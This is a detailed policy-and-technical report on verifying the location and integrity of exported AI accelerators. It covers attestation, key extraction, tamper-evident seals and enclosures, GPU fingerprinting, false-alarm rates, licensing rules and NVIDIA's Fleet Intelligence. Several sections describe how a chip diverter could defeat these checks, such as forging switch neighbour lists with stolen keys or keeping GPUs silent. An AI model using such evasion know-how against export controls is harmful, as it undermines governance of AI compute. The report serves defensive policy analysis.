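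The alternative is an authenticated link. If A and B have recently exchanged encrypted data over that link at a speed only the fabric can sustain, B must be close enough to A to share the fabric.

If the verifier has neither timing nor authenticated links, the owner may be able to hide a GPU's removal. Suppose a server's host processor is still at the approved site and passes a delay check, but one of its eight GPUs is abroad. The owner can forward that GPU's signed report and submit it with the other seven. The verifier then has eight genuine reports and the host processor's location, but no evidence of where the missing GPU is. Only the neighbour lists might still reveal that it was moved.

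DCEA has a similar limit, since it ties a virtual machine to the server's processor and TPM but does not cover the GPUs. A verifier would still need a secure connection between the processor and each GPU, and a way to rule out a relay over that connection. Packaging the host processor and accelerator together can help. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* points out that newer designs do this, which limits how far apart the two can be. An owner who wanted to leave the processor behind would then have to physically separate them.

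The verifier can also time several GPUs separately and compare the results. If the circles for two GPUs that should share a baseboard do not overlap, the GPUs can't be in the same server. Overlapping circles are much weaker evidence that they share one, because a circle 79 km in radius can contain many data centres.

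## Physical attacks on the proof, and the defences

All these checks depend on a device's private key staying inside the device. An owner who extracted a GPU's key could use an ordinary computer to sign any firmware measurements and neighbour list in the GPU's name.

Cloud customers can usually accept the risk of physical attack because they trust the owner of the building. But a diverter owns the hardware and can work on it in private for months. Someone with a thousand GPUs can sacrifice a few while learning how to attack them. The chip has to withstand these attacks without help from guards or cameras.

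### Keys taken from processors

According to Rezabek and colleagues, researchers have extracted attestation keys from commercial processors with equipment costing under $1,000. The keys belong to the features that Intel and AMD host processors use to isolate a customer's work from the machine's operator. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon Scalable server processors and the newer Xeon 6. Earlier methods worked on the third generation, and Intel acknowledges that attackers with direct access to the hardware can use those methods against attestation keys. SC Media reports that the newer research also extracted keys from AMD's isolation feature, SEV-SNP.

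Neither company plans a fix. Intel repeated that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, meaning it does not promise to defend against them. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for offering no mitigation. Vendors do sometimes fix such flaws, however. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025 for a different out-of-scope flaw that also required physical access.

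Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* names NVIDIA's confidential computing alongside the Intel and AMD products because a GPU's confidential mode relies on an Intel or AMD processor to isolate virtual machines (Nertney and Mandakolathur, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, 2025). Someone with the processor's attestation key could falsely certify that a protected virtual machine controls the GPU. A customer could then send confidential data to an unprotected machine, even though the GPU's own report was genuine.

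A regulator is in a better position than that customer, because the GPU's report still identifies the GPU. But the regulator can no longer trust its own verifier running in a confidential virtual machine on the owner's server. The data-centre design of Rezabek and colleagues has the same weakness, because its proof depends on the processor's keys being safe.

Intel's and AMD's notices concern host processors, so they are not evidence that anyone can read the key in a GPU's fuses. Tee and Happel think this may be possible with specialised laboratory equipment. NVIDIA does not promise that the key is safe from this, because its confidential computing also excludes advanced physical attacks from its scope.

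### What the owner gains from each key

The damage from an extracted key depends on which other devices' reports can reveal the forgery. Suppose the owner of the Hopper baseboard described earlier, with GPUs g1 to g8 and switches s1 to s4, extracts g5's key, sends g5 abroad and leaves a computer at the approved site to answer in its place. The computer signs the verifier's nonce with g5's key, replies to a nearby landmark quickly enough to pass the location check and lists s1 to s4 as its neighbours. A verifier that checked only this report would accept g5's identity, firmware and location.

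The switches' reports would still expose the removal. Each switch signs a list of its connected GPUs, and g5 would be missing from all four lists. To hide that, the owner would have to forge the lists, which takes four more keys. The other seven GPUs' reports list only switches, so the owner wouldn't need their keys. Hiding the removal of one GPU therefore takes five of the baseboard's 12 keys, unless the owner can build a device that imitates g5 on the NVLink connections.

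| Keys the owner has extracted | What the owner can fake | What a verifier can still establish |
|---|---|---|
| g5 | g5's identity, firmware and neighbour list | g5 is missing from all four switches' lists |
| g5 and s1 | The above, and s1's report | g5 is missing from the other three switches' lists |
| g5 and all four switches | The reports of an intact baseboard | The other seven GPUs answered and run the expected firmware |
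| All 12 | The whole baseboard, using an ordinary computer | Someone with the keys answered |

In the last case, a landmark can still establish a maximum distance to the answering computer, but that distance is no longer evidence of where any of the GPUs are.

Giving each device its own key limits the damage further. If every H100 had the same key, one extraction would let the owner imitate all of them. With separate keys, faking responses from 1,000 missing GPUs would take at least 1,000 successful extractions. The equipment is reusable, so most of the cost would be skilled labour and ruined chips. NVIDIA can also revoke one GPU's certificate without affecting the others, provided it learns that the key was stolen. One sign would be responses under the same identity from two distant places at almost the same time.

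The keys that sign certificates are much more valuable. A thief with a provisioning facility's key could certify GPUs that don't exist, or certify a new key under a real GPU's serial number. A verifier can protect itself by keeping an assembly record of each part's public key as well as its serial number. The thief could then still produce a valid certificate for a false g5, but not a signature that verifies against g5's recorded public key.

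Separate keys give less protection if the devices holding them share a design. The five external security chips in a GB200 switch tray each have their own key, but NVIDIA documents them as one type of component, so an attack that worked on one would probably work on the rest. The tray's TPM comes from a different manufacturer and might require a different attack. This helps only if the TPM's evidence is relevant to what is being checked; a record of how the operating system started, for example, can't show that a GPU is missing.

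### Seals and inspections

The simplest physical defence is a tamper-evident seal, which leaves a mark that an inspector can find if someone opens a machine, but does not stop them from opening it. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material. Data centres usually have the cameras already. People have apparently found ways to defeat some Cold War seals, but Petrie and Aarne expect that doing this to a large share of a data centre's accelerators would be hard to hide.

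Inspectors can detect widespread tampering by checking the seals on a random sample of servers. Suppose a site has 1,000 sealed servers and the owner has opened 50. An inspector who checks 60 at random has about a 96% chance of picking at least one of the opened servers. If the owner has opened only one, the chance is 6%. Both figures assume that the inspector recognises a broken seal on sight. Seals are therefore better suited to a regulator worried about hundreds of missing GPUs than to one worried about a single server.

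A seal also stays whole when someone ships the sealed server abroad, so the regulator still needs a separate check of location.

### Enclosures that respond to opening

A tamper-responding enclosure detects an attempt to open it and acts before the attacker can reach the key. One design embeds a fine conductive mesh in the walls and continuously measures its resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone cuts or drills through the mesh. Other sensors can detect unusual temperatures, voltages, light or radiation. A battery keeps the sensors running when the machine has no power, such as during shipping.

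When the sensors detect tampering, the enclosure erases the private key. To alert someone as well, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator send a frequent "all OK" signal and that somebody investigate when it stops. In the FlexHEG proposal, the tamper circuit is separate from the processor that enforces the rules. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, this is meant to stop anyone triggering the erasure remotely.

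Banks and other institutions have long kept cryptographic keys in small devices of this kind. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four products from IBM and Private Machines had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for such hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, but they could not estimate the cost per device. That cost matters for smuggling because an attack that takes a laboratory several weeks per chip is little use to someone moving thousands of chips.

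Another option, a physically unclonable function (PUF), needs no battery. It turns tiny manufacturing differences into a secret number. The enclosure could derive its key from the electrical properties of its own walls, so that damaging the walls would destroy the key. Deriving the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running machine, so Petrie and Aarne consider combining a PUF with active sensors.

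Erasing the key prevents a chip from making false statements, but the chip can still compute, so a diverter who never intends to answer another check loses nothing. Petrie and Aarne therefore recommend tamper evidence for verifying how chips have been used, and permanent disablement for controlling how they will be used. A disabling enclosure could damage the chip with a voltage surge or trip thousands of one-time switches inside it. The surge could work with existing chip designs, but the switches would have to be built in from the start. With either method, a false alarm would permanently disable an expensive accelerator.

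### Cooling, repairs and cost

Devices with top security ratings are much easier to enclose than an accelerator because they produce much less heat. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. A protective layer between the chip and its cooling plate has to be very thin and conduct heat well. If the layer surrounds both, something has to carry the heat through it.

For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through a metal foam that blocks any straight path into the enclosure. For liquid cooling, the pipes could pass through its wall, or a sealed loop inside could transfer heat to a second loop outside. The sealed loop avoids openings for coolant but adds a heat exchanger. An enclosure for current racks would need to support liquid cooling, which NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks require to pack their chips so closely.

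A large enclosure around a standard tray or rack is quicker to develop because it needs less tailoring to each accelerator. But opening it for repairs weakens its security, and the more chips it holds, the sooner one will fail.

| GPUs in one enclosure | Chance of at least one failure in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 8 | 34% |
| 72 | 98% |

A rack-sized enclosure would therefore need spare GPUs or a trusted repair service that could open and reseal it. Spares are practical in NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, where the switches can route around a dead GPU. They work less well in systems such as Google's, which connect chips in a grid and rely on each chip to pass data along. One attack on the enclosure would also expose all 72 GPUs.

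No one has measured the cost of a protected accelerator. Petrie and Aarne instead set rough targets for the cost increase buyers might tolerate: 1–2% in normal circumstances, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with high-level political support.

### FlexHEG's guarantee processor

An enclosure also protects any faults or back doors in the accelerator inside it, so FlexHEG adds its rule-enforcing computer, the guarantee processor, which checks the accelerator's activity and signs the result. Because this processor can be much simpler than a GPU, its designers could publish the complete design for outsiders to inspect. The designers could also scan randomly chosen chips to confirm that the factory followed that design. Another safeguard is to use three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and act on the majority answer.

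The processor needs reliable information about the accelerator, so its position matters. Petrie and Aarne consider several:

- Inside the accelerator chip, it would have the best access to data and be hardest to remove, but the chip's maker would have to cooperate.
- In the network card, it would see traffic between servers and could go into existing machines. It would miss the NVLink traffic inside a rack.
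- In the replaceable management module that holds a server's BMC, it would be easy to install, but attackers could more easily feed it false readings.

Petrie and Aarne prefer an "interlock", where all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through a component that the guarantee processor can read. The processor could then control which other chips the accelerator exchanges data with, as encrypted cluster formation requires. The interlock has to keep up with this traffic. They estimate that encrypting everything an H100 sends over NVLink would take computation equal to about 3% of the chip's capacity, or 11% for all traffic to its memory.

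*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that a guarantee processor could also require a firmware update about every three months and block the accelerator if none arrived. A smuggled GPU that received no updates would stop working within months, unless its new owner defeated the enclosure. Whoever signs the updates could also shut down honest owners' machines by withholding them, so buyers would care a great deal about who that was.

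FlexHEG remains mostly a design. An existing prototype measures an accelerator's power use, which can indicate what kind of work it is doing. Petrie and Aarne wanted the full system ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, but that goal depended on adding parts to existing accelerators. For protection built into new chips, they estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years from the time a manufacturer starts work until protected chips displace the others in frontier AI development. A manufacturer that started in October 2026 would reach that point between mid-2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne are confident that some version is feasible but concede that early ones may have weaker security. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) that commercial GPUs still lack tamper-evident ways to monitor their use.

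### Recognising a chip by its physical traits

Manufacturing leaves small differences between chips of the same model, and some of these affect how fast each part of a chip responds. If software could measure the differences reliably, a verifier could recognise a GPU without new hardware and without relying on a key that someone might steal.

Tee and Happel built a test of this kind by making a GPU's many processing units race to increase a shared counter. The order in which the units reach the counter varies from one GPU to another and serves as a fingerprint. Their program also takes a seed, a number that determines which threads compete and how long each one waits, so each seed produces a different fingerprint.

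1. Before selling the GPU, the maker or a regulator runs the program with many random seeds and stores the fingerprints.
2. During a later check, the verifier sends a seed that it has never used with that GPU.
3. The GPU runs the program and returns the result.
4. The verifier adds up the differences between this result and each stored fingerprint for the seed, and picks the closest match.

An unused seed serves the same purpose as a nonce. Tee and Happel tested two seeds on each of 24 rented H200s, with ten runs per seed (480 runs in total). They used eight of every ten runs for registration and the other two for checking. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). Taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100%, but the interval of 98.5% to 100% still allows an error rate of up to 1.5%, or 1,500 mistakes among 100,000 GPUs.

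Alpay and Alpay mapped how long each of a GPU's processing units takes to read from different parts of memory. Their program matched all 358 units to the correct GPU. But the units came from only two GPUs of different models, an RTX 5090 with 170 units and an RTX PRO 6000 with 188, which a verifier could tell apart by counting units. The program did not rely on anything that simple, because Alpay and Alpay removed overall differences in speed before comparing the maps. They cite earlier research for the claim that the maps also differ between two GPUs of the same model, but did not show this themselves. Export enforcement depends on that claim, because a diverter would replace a missing GPU with another of the same model.

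| | Tee and Happel | Alpay and Alpay |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs in the identification test | 24 of one model | 2 of different models |
| Correct identifications | 98.8% with one run, 100% with two | 100% |
| Test of drift over time | None | 6 hours on one GPU |
| Test across temperatures | None | None; the median was 62 °C |
| Test of deliberate imitation | None | None |

During the six-hour test, Alpay and Alpay kept the RTX 5090 fully loaded and measured it about once a minute. The average reading time changed by 0.029 clock cycles, and every map correlated almost perfectly with the first. This is good evidence that the fingerprint is stable for six hours at a steady temperature, but an exported GPU may be in service for years, and it will go through shipping, restarts and perhaps a change from air to liquid cooling. If the fingerprint drifted too far, an honest owner's GPU would look like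 a substitute.

Web browser tracking gives a rough idea of the problem. Bitdefender's *Researchers Discover How to Use GPU-Based Fingerprinting for User Tracking* describes a study of 2,550 devices in which a GPU fingerprint extended the average time a website could track a user from 17.5 to 28 days. Browser updates and other software changes also interrupt tracking, so the 28-day figure does not measure how quickly GPUs change. In *DRAWNAPART*, a successor study by Laor, Mehanna and colleagues (2026) extends the method to detect spoofing, in which one device poses as another.

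Imitation is the harder problem for export enforcement, because the owner can study the real GPU. An owner who could predict the GPU's response to a new seed could move the GPU and leave software in its place to produce the responses. Tee and Happel say ruling this out would take repeated attempts to break the method, informed by inside knowledge of how GPUs work. The latency map may be easier to fake, because Alpay and Alpay describe no seed that changes it from one check to the next. An owner who controlled the server might be able to submit a stored map.

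Unlike public keys, the stored fingerprints also have to be kept secret, because anyone who obtained them could answer future challenges without the GPU. The verifier has to collect enough of them before the sale. One check a week for five years would use 260 seeds. At eight runs per seed and 2.9 seconds per run, registration would take about 100 minutes per GPU.

The program's 2.9-second running time is a bigger obstacle to checking location. Tee and Happel propose subtracting the expected running time from the measured delay. An owner who made the program run 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide an extra 2,900 km of fibre between the verifier and the chip. The chip in the earlier example could move from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen and still appear to reply on time. A fast reply computed from a shared secret would solve the timing problem, but the verifier would again be relying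 on a secret inside the chip.

Timed puzzles could make imitation less worthwhile even if fingerprints prove unreliable. Monfared and colleagues tested tasks such as large matrix multiplications, which a GPU finishes much sooner than an ordinary computer. They present the results as indicators of GPU activity, not as proof. A small computer holding an extracted key would fail such a puzzle, so the owner would have to replace the removed GPU with a comparable one. If the verifier challenged every GPU at once and set time limits that only the controlled model could meet, the owner would need one such GPU at the site for each one removed, and would gain nothing from the swap.

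## Failures that need no physical attack

Attestation can produce a wrong result, or none, even when every private key stays secret. The causes are mostly ordinary, such as firmware bugs, outdated records and blocked network ports. They affect honest owners as well as smugglers, so a regulator has to plan for them.

### Flaws in genuine firmware

An attacker can exploit a bug after genuine firmware has started, so a matching measurement does not rule out compromise. If the compromised firmware can request signatures from the part of the GPU that holds the attestation key, the server's owner can get a false neighbour list signed without learning the key.

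The owner would still have to control the four switches to hide the removal of g5 from the Hopper baseboard. But one software bug could do more damage than several stolen keys, because an attack can work on every device that runs the flawed version, while extracting keys takes laboratory work on each chip.

Related features, which AMD and Intel processors use to isolate virtual machines, have had many such flaws. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen studies of these flaws and note that fixing them requires timely updates to firmware and microcode (the processor's own low-level instructions).

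The first remedy is a patch. The verifier can then set a minimum version and reject reports from anything older. The device can also have its own minimum. According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, downgrading the Hopper baseboard firmware from version 1.8.0 to 1.7.1 or earlier isn't supported. A minimum on the device stops an owner from reinstalling a flawed version, but it also gives careful owners a reason to wait before updating.

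Revocation is the other remedy, and its effect depends on which certificate NVIDIA revokes. If it revokes the certificate for a version's reference values, that version fails on every GPU, and NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells owners to switch to another version. If it revokes a GPU's own certificate, the guide recommends that the owner stop using the GPU and replace it. NVIDIA also has a milder status, "CERT_HOLD", which adds a warning to the attestation result. In the standard for certificates, a hold is a suspension that the issuer can lift. A regulator would need to decide beforehand whether a GPU with this warning passes.

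These measures help only once the verifier has been updated, which can be delayed if it relies on stored revocation data. If the bug is in start-up code that the factory made permanent, no patch can remove it. The regulator would then have to reject every chip of that model or rely on other evidence, such as inspections.

### Chips that never get the update

An unpatched GPU keeps computing, but once the verifier raises the minimum version it accepts, the GPU fails every check, even if it has never left its rack. If the verifier doesn't raise the minimum, an owner who wants to cheat can decline the patch and still pass the version check.

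A regulator could give owners a deadline to update, say 90 days, and then classify any GPU still running the old version as "unverified". That is more accurate than "tampered with", because an old version is evidence only that nobody updated it. The owner would then have to update the GPU or be treated like the owner of a GPU that doesn't respond. Anyone who knows about the flaw can exploit it during those 90 days, so a serious flaw would justify a shorter deadline.

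Some owners have no update to install because the maker has stopped supporting the product. Their GPUs may also fail attestation because the certificates for the reference values expire. Those in Intel's sample result expire in late 2027. Unless NVIDIA renews them, a GPU still running the same firmware in 2028 will be able to prove its identity, but the verifier will have no valid reference values to compare its measurements with.

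### Outdated values and faulty services

A legitimate repair can make a sound GPU fail attestation. On certain Hopper GPUs, diagnostics can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel by programming fuses, so the owner doesn't have to send the GPU back. NVIDIA warns that this changes the GPU's measurements and that drivers older than r550.127.05 don't recognise the new values. With those drivers, attestation fails with a measurement mismatch, which tampering would also produce.

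The remedy is a newer driver. NVIDIA suggests that owners show its advisory to their security teams in the meantime, but a regulator shouldn't accept the advisory as an excuse, because it describes a possible cause, which may not be why a particular GPU failed. It would be better to have the owner update the driver and repeat the check, because the update should fix this fault but shouldn't let a GPU with altered firmware pass.

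The verifier's own software can also go out of date. NVIDIA's *Releases* page for its revocation service records an August 2025 change to how software presents its access key. Old versions of NVIDIA's verification tools don't support the new method, so a regulator who missed the change could have lost access to revocation data.

Attestation can also fail because a remote service is down or slow. Intel warns that its attestation service issues no token if NVIDIA's remote service is down, and that during a long delay the nonce may expire before the check finishes. It advises customers to have their software retry. NVIDIA's service returns different error codes for a revoked certificate and for a failure to reach the revocation service, and a regulator's records should preserve that difference.

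Faulty software rollouts cause most of Google's attestation failures, and they tend to affect many machines together. When failures rise during a rollout, Google Cloud stops it automatically and alerts its engineers. If reinstalling a machine's software doesn't help, they reverse the rollout or issue a fix. A regulator can't stop an owner's rollout, but could check whether failures follow an update. If thousands of GPUs belonging to different owners fail within hours of installing the same update, the update is the likely cause. The regulator should still recheck all of them after the fix, since someone could have removed a few GPUs while attestation was failing.

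### A hundred false alarms a day

Suppose a regulator checks 100,000 GPUs once a day, and that a sound GPU fails 0.1% of the time. That gives:

100,000 × 0.001 = 100 false alerts a day

Over a year, this is 36,500 false alerts. Suppose smugglers also remove 500 of the GPUs during the year, and each removal triggers one alert. Then only about one alert in 74 comes from a real removal, and investigators who keep finding nothing will probably stop investigating carefully.

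How far the regulator can reduce the number of alerts depends on their causes. If 5% of GPUs fail each year, as in the earlier example of enclosures, about 14 a day need replacing, and each replacement can cause an alert until someone updates the machine policy. Suppose another six alerts come from outdated reference values, and the other 80 from temporary faults such as timeouts.

The easiest remedy is to check again an hour later. If the temporary faults are independent, almost none of the 80 GPUs will fail twice, whereas a GPU that has left the country will fail both checks. During an outage the faults aren't independent, so the second check has to wait until the service recovers. The regulator can then compare the remaining alerts with repair records. If the records account for 12 of the 14 replacements, eight false alerts are left.

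| Stage | False alerts per day | Share of alerts that are real removals |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 100 | 1.4% |
| After a second check | 20 | 6% |
| After comparison with repair records | 8 | 15% |

A small office can handle eight or nine cases a day. The regulator shouldn't allow unlimited retries, though, because an owner whose deception works only sometimes would eventually pass.

Repair records are also the easiest part of this process to abuse. An owner could report 500 working GPUs as broken, and they would be hard to spot among the 5,000 that do break each year. To prevent this, a record could count only after the maker's repair centre confirms that it has received the old GPU. If the GPU still works well enough to sign, the centre can challenge it one last time. If it is burnt out, someone has to examine it, and owners who destroy broken GPUs on site would have to keep them until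 then. This delays disposal for honest owners but adds little other burden.

### When a chip does not answer

A smuggler can avoid failing any check by never letting the GPU respond. Better attestation can't prevent this because, as Gu and colleagues note, confidential computing doesn't protect availability, and whoever controls the host can cut off access to the GPU at will.

A GPU may also fail to report for many innocent reasons. It may be broken or in a warehouse. NVIDIA tells users of its monitoring software to check their firewall rules if the software can't reach NVIDIA's service. Version 1.6.0 of the Hopper baseboard firmware had a known problem that could make a server lose communication with a GPU in Protected PCIe mode during start-up, even though the GPU was still in its socket.

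Some sites deliberately keep their machines off outside networks. For these sites, NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* page describes Trust Outpost, which stores reference values and revocation data on site. The owner can then check the GPUs, but the results don't reach a regulator. A courier could carry a nonce in and the signed reports out. The reports would show that the GPUs signed after the regulator chose the nonce, which might have been several days earlier. An outside landmark couldn't time the replies, so an inspector would have to bring one into the building.

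A regulator has four basic options when a GPU stays silent past some deadline.

| Rule | Effect on a smuggler | Cost to an honest owner |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the silence | None | None |
| Require an explanation | The smuggler has to lie on record | Staff time, and disclosure of faults and unused stock |
| Inspect the site | The smuggler has to produce the GPU | Interrupted work, and outsiders in a secure building |
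| Let an operating licence lapse | The GPU slows down or stops, wherever it is | Lost computing time whenever a renewal fails |

Taking no action when a chip stops reporting places no burden on honest owners, but it lets any owner avoid all the other checks by keeping the chip silent. Requiring only an explanation is little better, because a shell company that is about to disappear won't mind lying.

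Inspections make explanations more credible. Suppose an owner says that 1,000 silent GPUs are in storage, when 200 of them are actually abroad. An inspector who asks to see 20 chosen at random from the list has about a 99% chance of picking at least one that isn't there. Printed serial numbers are easy to copy, so the inspector would have to plug each chosen GPU into a test server and challenge it. Ansari rates inspection as possible with current technology, but notes that it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. It also requires the host country's permission.

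Only one of the four rules, the lapsing licence, affects a GPU after it has gone abroad. The GPU would regularly need a signed renewal, which the regulator would issue only after a successful check. Ansari describes a design from the research organisation RAND in which a GPU without a current licence falls to 1% of its normal performance, so a day's work takes more than three months.

The length of the licence determines who bears the risk. With a 90-day licence, a smuggler who renews just before moving the GPU gets almost 90 days of full use. A seven-day licence cuts this to a week, but an eight-day network failure would then bring an honest owner's data centre almost to a halt. A hospital or a bank might refuse to buy chips on those terms. Isolated sites would need someone to carry in a new licence every week.

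Ansari argues that the main objection to remote disablement is the power it gives to whoever controls the renewals, which today would mostly be the United States. One proposal is to require several governments to agree, but nobody has worked out a detailed design. The hardware also needs more research and development.

For chips already in use, the most practical rule is therefore to require an explanation after a few weeks and to inspect a random sample of the GPUs that owners report as stored or broken. This would catch large-scale diversion by owners who remain in business and let inspectors in, but it would do little about a shell company that has already closed.

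### Gaps in coverage

A check can't cover a component that has no way to attest. NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with the Hopper generation, so a regulator can't count on comparable evidence from earlier models. Some newer tools don't support attestation on Hopper GPUs either. NVIDIA sells a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence, which collects information from software on the owner's servers, and NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* guide states that the service's attestation works only with Blackwell and later GPUs. The H100, a Hopper GPU, can still attest through NVIDIA's other software, but its owner would have to run a separate system.

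Support for different components has also arrived at different times. NVIDIA's revocation service covered the H100 from July 2023 but didn't cover NVSwitches until August 2024. In between, a verifier could use the service to check whether NVIDIA had revoked a GPU's certificate, but not a switch's.

A server that mixes GPU generations can fail to produce evidence even for the GPUs that support attestation. The C version of Intel's software for collecting GPU evidence stops with an error if any GPU in the server is from an unsupported generation, so one old card can prevent seven new ones from attesting. The Go version collects reports from whichever GPUs it supports. A regulator should prefer the Go version's approach but require a list of the GPUs it left out, because otherwise an owner could hide a missing GPU by calling it unsupported.

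For a part without a root of trust, such as an older network card, the choices are to replace it, have another component measure its firmware, or record it as unverified. Replacement is expensive, and another component may not be able to read the card's firmware reliably. Most large sites will therefore have some unverified parts for years. That is tolerable for a network card if the GPUs and switches can all attest. It is more serious if the GPUs can't, because buyers who plan to divert chips can choose models that nobody can check.

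In a cluster with accelerators from several makers, a verifier may be able to check each maker's group of chips but have no evidence of how the groups connect.

### Dependence on the manufacturer

NVIDIA certifies the device keys, publishes the reference values, decides which certificates to revoke and runs the recommended verifier. A mistake in any of these jobs can make sound GPUs fail attestation or flawed ones pass. A government could also order NVIDIA to approve altered firmware or revoke the certificates of a foreign customer's GPUs. NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in the results, since evidence that its customers divert chips could reduce its sales.

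Running a verifier elsewhere removes only part of this dependence, because even a local verifier needs NVIDIA's reference values and certificate status. Trust Outpost has the same limit, and access to it requires an agreement with NVIDIA. An independent verifier can catch errors in NVIDIA's comparisons, but any error in the reference values it receives will carry over into its own results.

A public log would make the reference values harder to manipulate. The maker would add each new value to a list that anyone could copy, along with a hash of the whole list so far. Altering an old entry would change every later hash, and people with earlier copies would notice. If verifiers accepted only values on the list, the maker could not quietly approve special firmware for one customer. IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API* page describes an NVIDIA service that already lets anyone list and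 download the company's reference files for GPUs, network cards and switches. An outside group could start archiving these files without NVIDIA's help, but verifiers would have to agree to consult the archive.

A log proves that the maker published a hash, but not that the hashed firmware is safe. To check its safety, outsiders need the source code and a way to reproduce the hash by building the firmware themselves. NVIDIA has published the code of its Fleet Intelligence software for others to audit, but that software runs on the server, not inside the GPU. The firmware that produces the GPU's signed report remains closed. Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain the control registers that the host can still read when confidential computing is on.

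One argument against wider access is that attackers can read published code too. After a patch, they can compare the old and new code to find the flaw that remains in GPUs nobody has updated. But secrecy gives limited protection, because a well-funded attacker can study the compiled firmware, while most independent reviewers don't have the time or money to do so. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA's security team, and a maker that opened its firmware could ask other researchers to do the same. A maker unwilling to publish the code could show it to accredited reviewers under a confidentiality agreement, though everyone else would then have to trust the reviewers.

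The other objection, confidentiality, applies mainly to records of individual GPUs. Competitors and foreign governments could use a public log of every check to learn how many GPUs a company has, when it buys more and perhaps where it keeps them. Ansari cites warnings that monitoring could leak strategic and commercial information, and that corrupt or oppressive governments could misuse chip registries. Publishing reference values is much less risky because they describe a firmware version, not its users. A regulator could therefore require a public log of reference values while keeping the results for individual GPUs private.

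## How attestation is being applied to exported chips

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence is the only large programme that now applies attestation to exported AI chips. NVIDIA introduced it to help data-centre operators find overheated, faulty or idle GPUs. By the end of 2026, NVIDIA had also decided to require some foreign customers to use it, so that US officials could check where its chips were. Meanwhile, Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would make some form of location check a condition of export.

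### What Fleet Intelligence collects

The owner installs a small program, the agent, on every server with GPUs. According to NVIDIA, the agent only reads data and can't change the server's settings. Most of this data is telemetry, such as each GPU's temperature, power use and memory errors, and the condition of its NVLink and network connections. The agent sends the data to NVIDIA's cloud, where the owner can view it on a dashboard. NVIDIA has published the agent's source code, and owners can save a sample of the output to see what leaves their site.

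On newer GPUs, the agent also requests attestation once a day or whenever the owner asks. It forwards each GPU's signed report to NVIDIA's remote attestation service, which returns a pass or fail to Fleet Intelligence. The owner can then download a summary of every GPU's result.

For export enforcement, the attestation is much stronger evidence than the telemetry. NVIDIA describes only the attestation evidence as signed, and the owner controls the server where the agent runs. An owner who had sold a GPU could write a program to keep sending plausible temperatures, but could not produce a new signed report without the GPU's key.

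NVIDIA said in its May 2026 announcement that Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs but supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. This leaves out many of the chips that smugglers have already moved. The non-profit C4ADS examined transactions from 2022 to 2025 and found $13.4 million worth of A100, H100 and AD102-series GPUs, all older than Blackwell, on Southeast Asian trade routes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

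Fleet Intelligence also appears to check each GPU separately. NVIDIA's description mentions no signed evidence from switches, baseboards or other GPUs in the same server, and it mentions NVLink only as a source of telemetry. If an owner moved one GPU from an eight-GPU server to another building and kept it online, all eight could still pass their daily attestation. NVIDIA's Protected PCIe tool checks the connections between GPUs and switches, but it is for Hopper servers, whose GPUs can't attest through Fleet Intelligence.

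### How it estimates location, and who sees the result

In December 2025, an NVIDIA official said the software would estimate a chip's location from delays in communication with NVIDIA's own servers, TRT World reported. The estimate identifies the country the chip is in, according to a Reuters report cited in Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026).

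A country-level estimate could distinguish Malaysia from China, but only if the GPU itself computes the timed reply. NVIDIA has not said whether it does.

NVIDIA's May announcement doesn't mention delay measurements. It says that owners can view their GPUs in "compute zones", including groups of servers enrolled at the same physical site or in the same cloud. If the owner chose the zone, it would only be the owner's claim about where those servers are. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that NVIDIA also didn't say in November which method it would use to verify location in government audits.

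Accounts differ on how much location data NVIDIA sees. Jacobs wrote in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that NVIDIA could see when its chips appeared in prohibited regions. Tom's Hardware later reported that NVIDIA does not automatically receive location data from every customer. Both may be right, because the dashboard runs on NVIDIA's cloud, and what NVIDIA's staff can see depends on the customer's settings and contract.

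NVIDIA says customers will use the tool in audits to verify their products' identity and location for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. The company under inspection would therefore supply the evidence. NVIDIA has not said whether BIS would choose the nonces and receive the signed results itself, or would have to accept a report that the customer downloaded and forwarded.

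### From an optional tool to a requirement

Fleet Intelligence was entirely optional at first. Jacobs judged it unlikely to do much against smuggling because an operator hiding smuggled chips could decline to install it. NVIDIA made the tool generally available in May 2026, free of charge.

On 6 November, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia now had to enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official NVIDIA Cloud Partners. Partners get NVIDIA's public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips. It was unclear from the report whether existing partners also had to enrol. Elsewhere, the tool was still voluntary.

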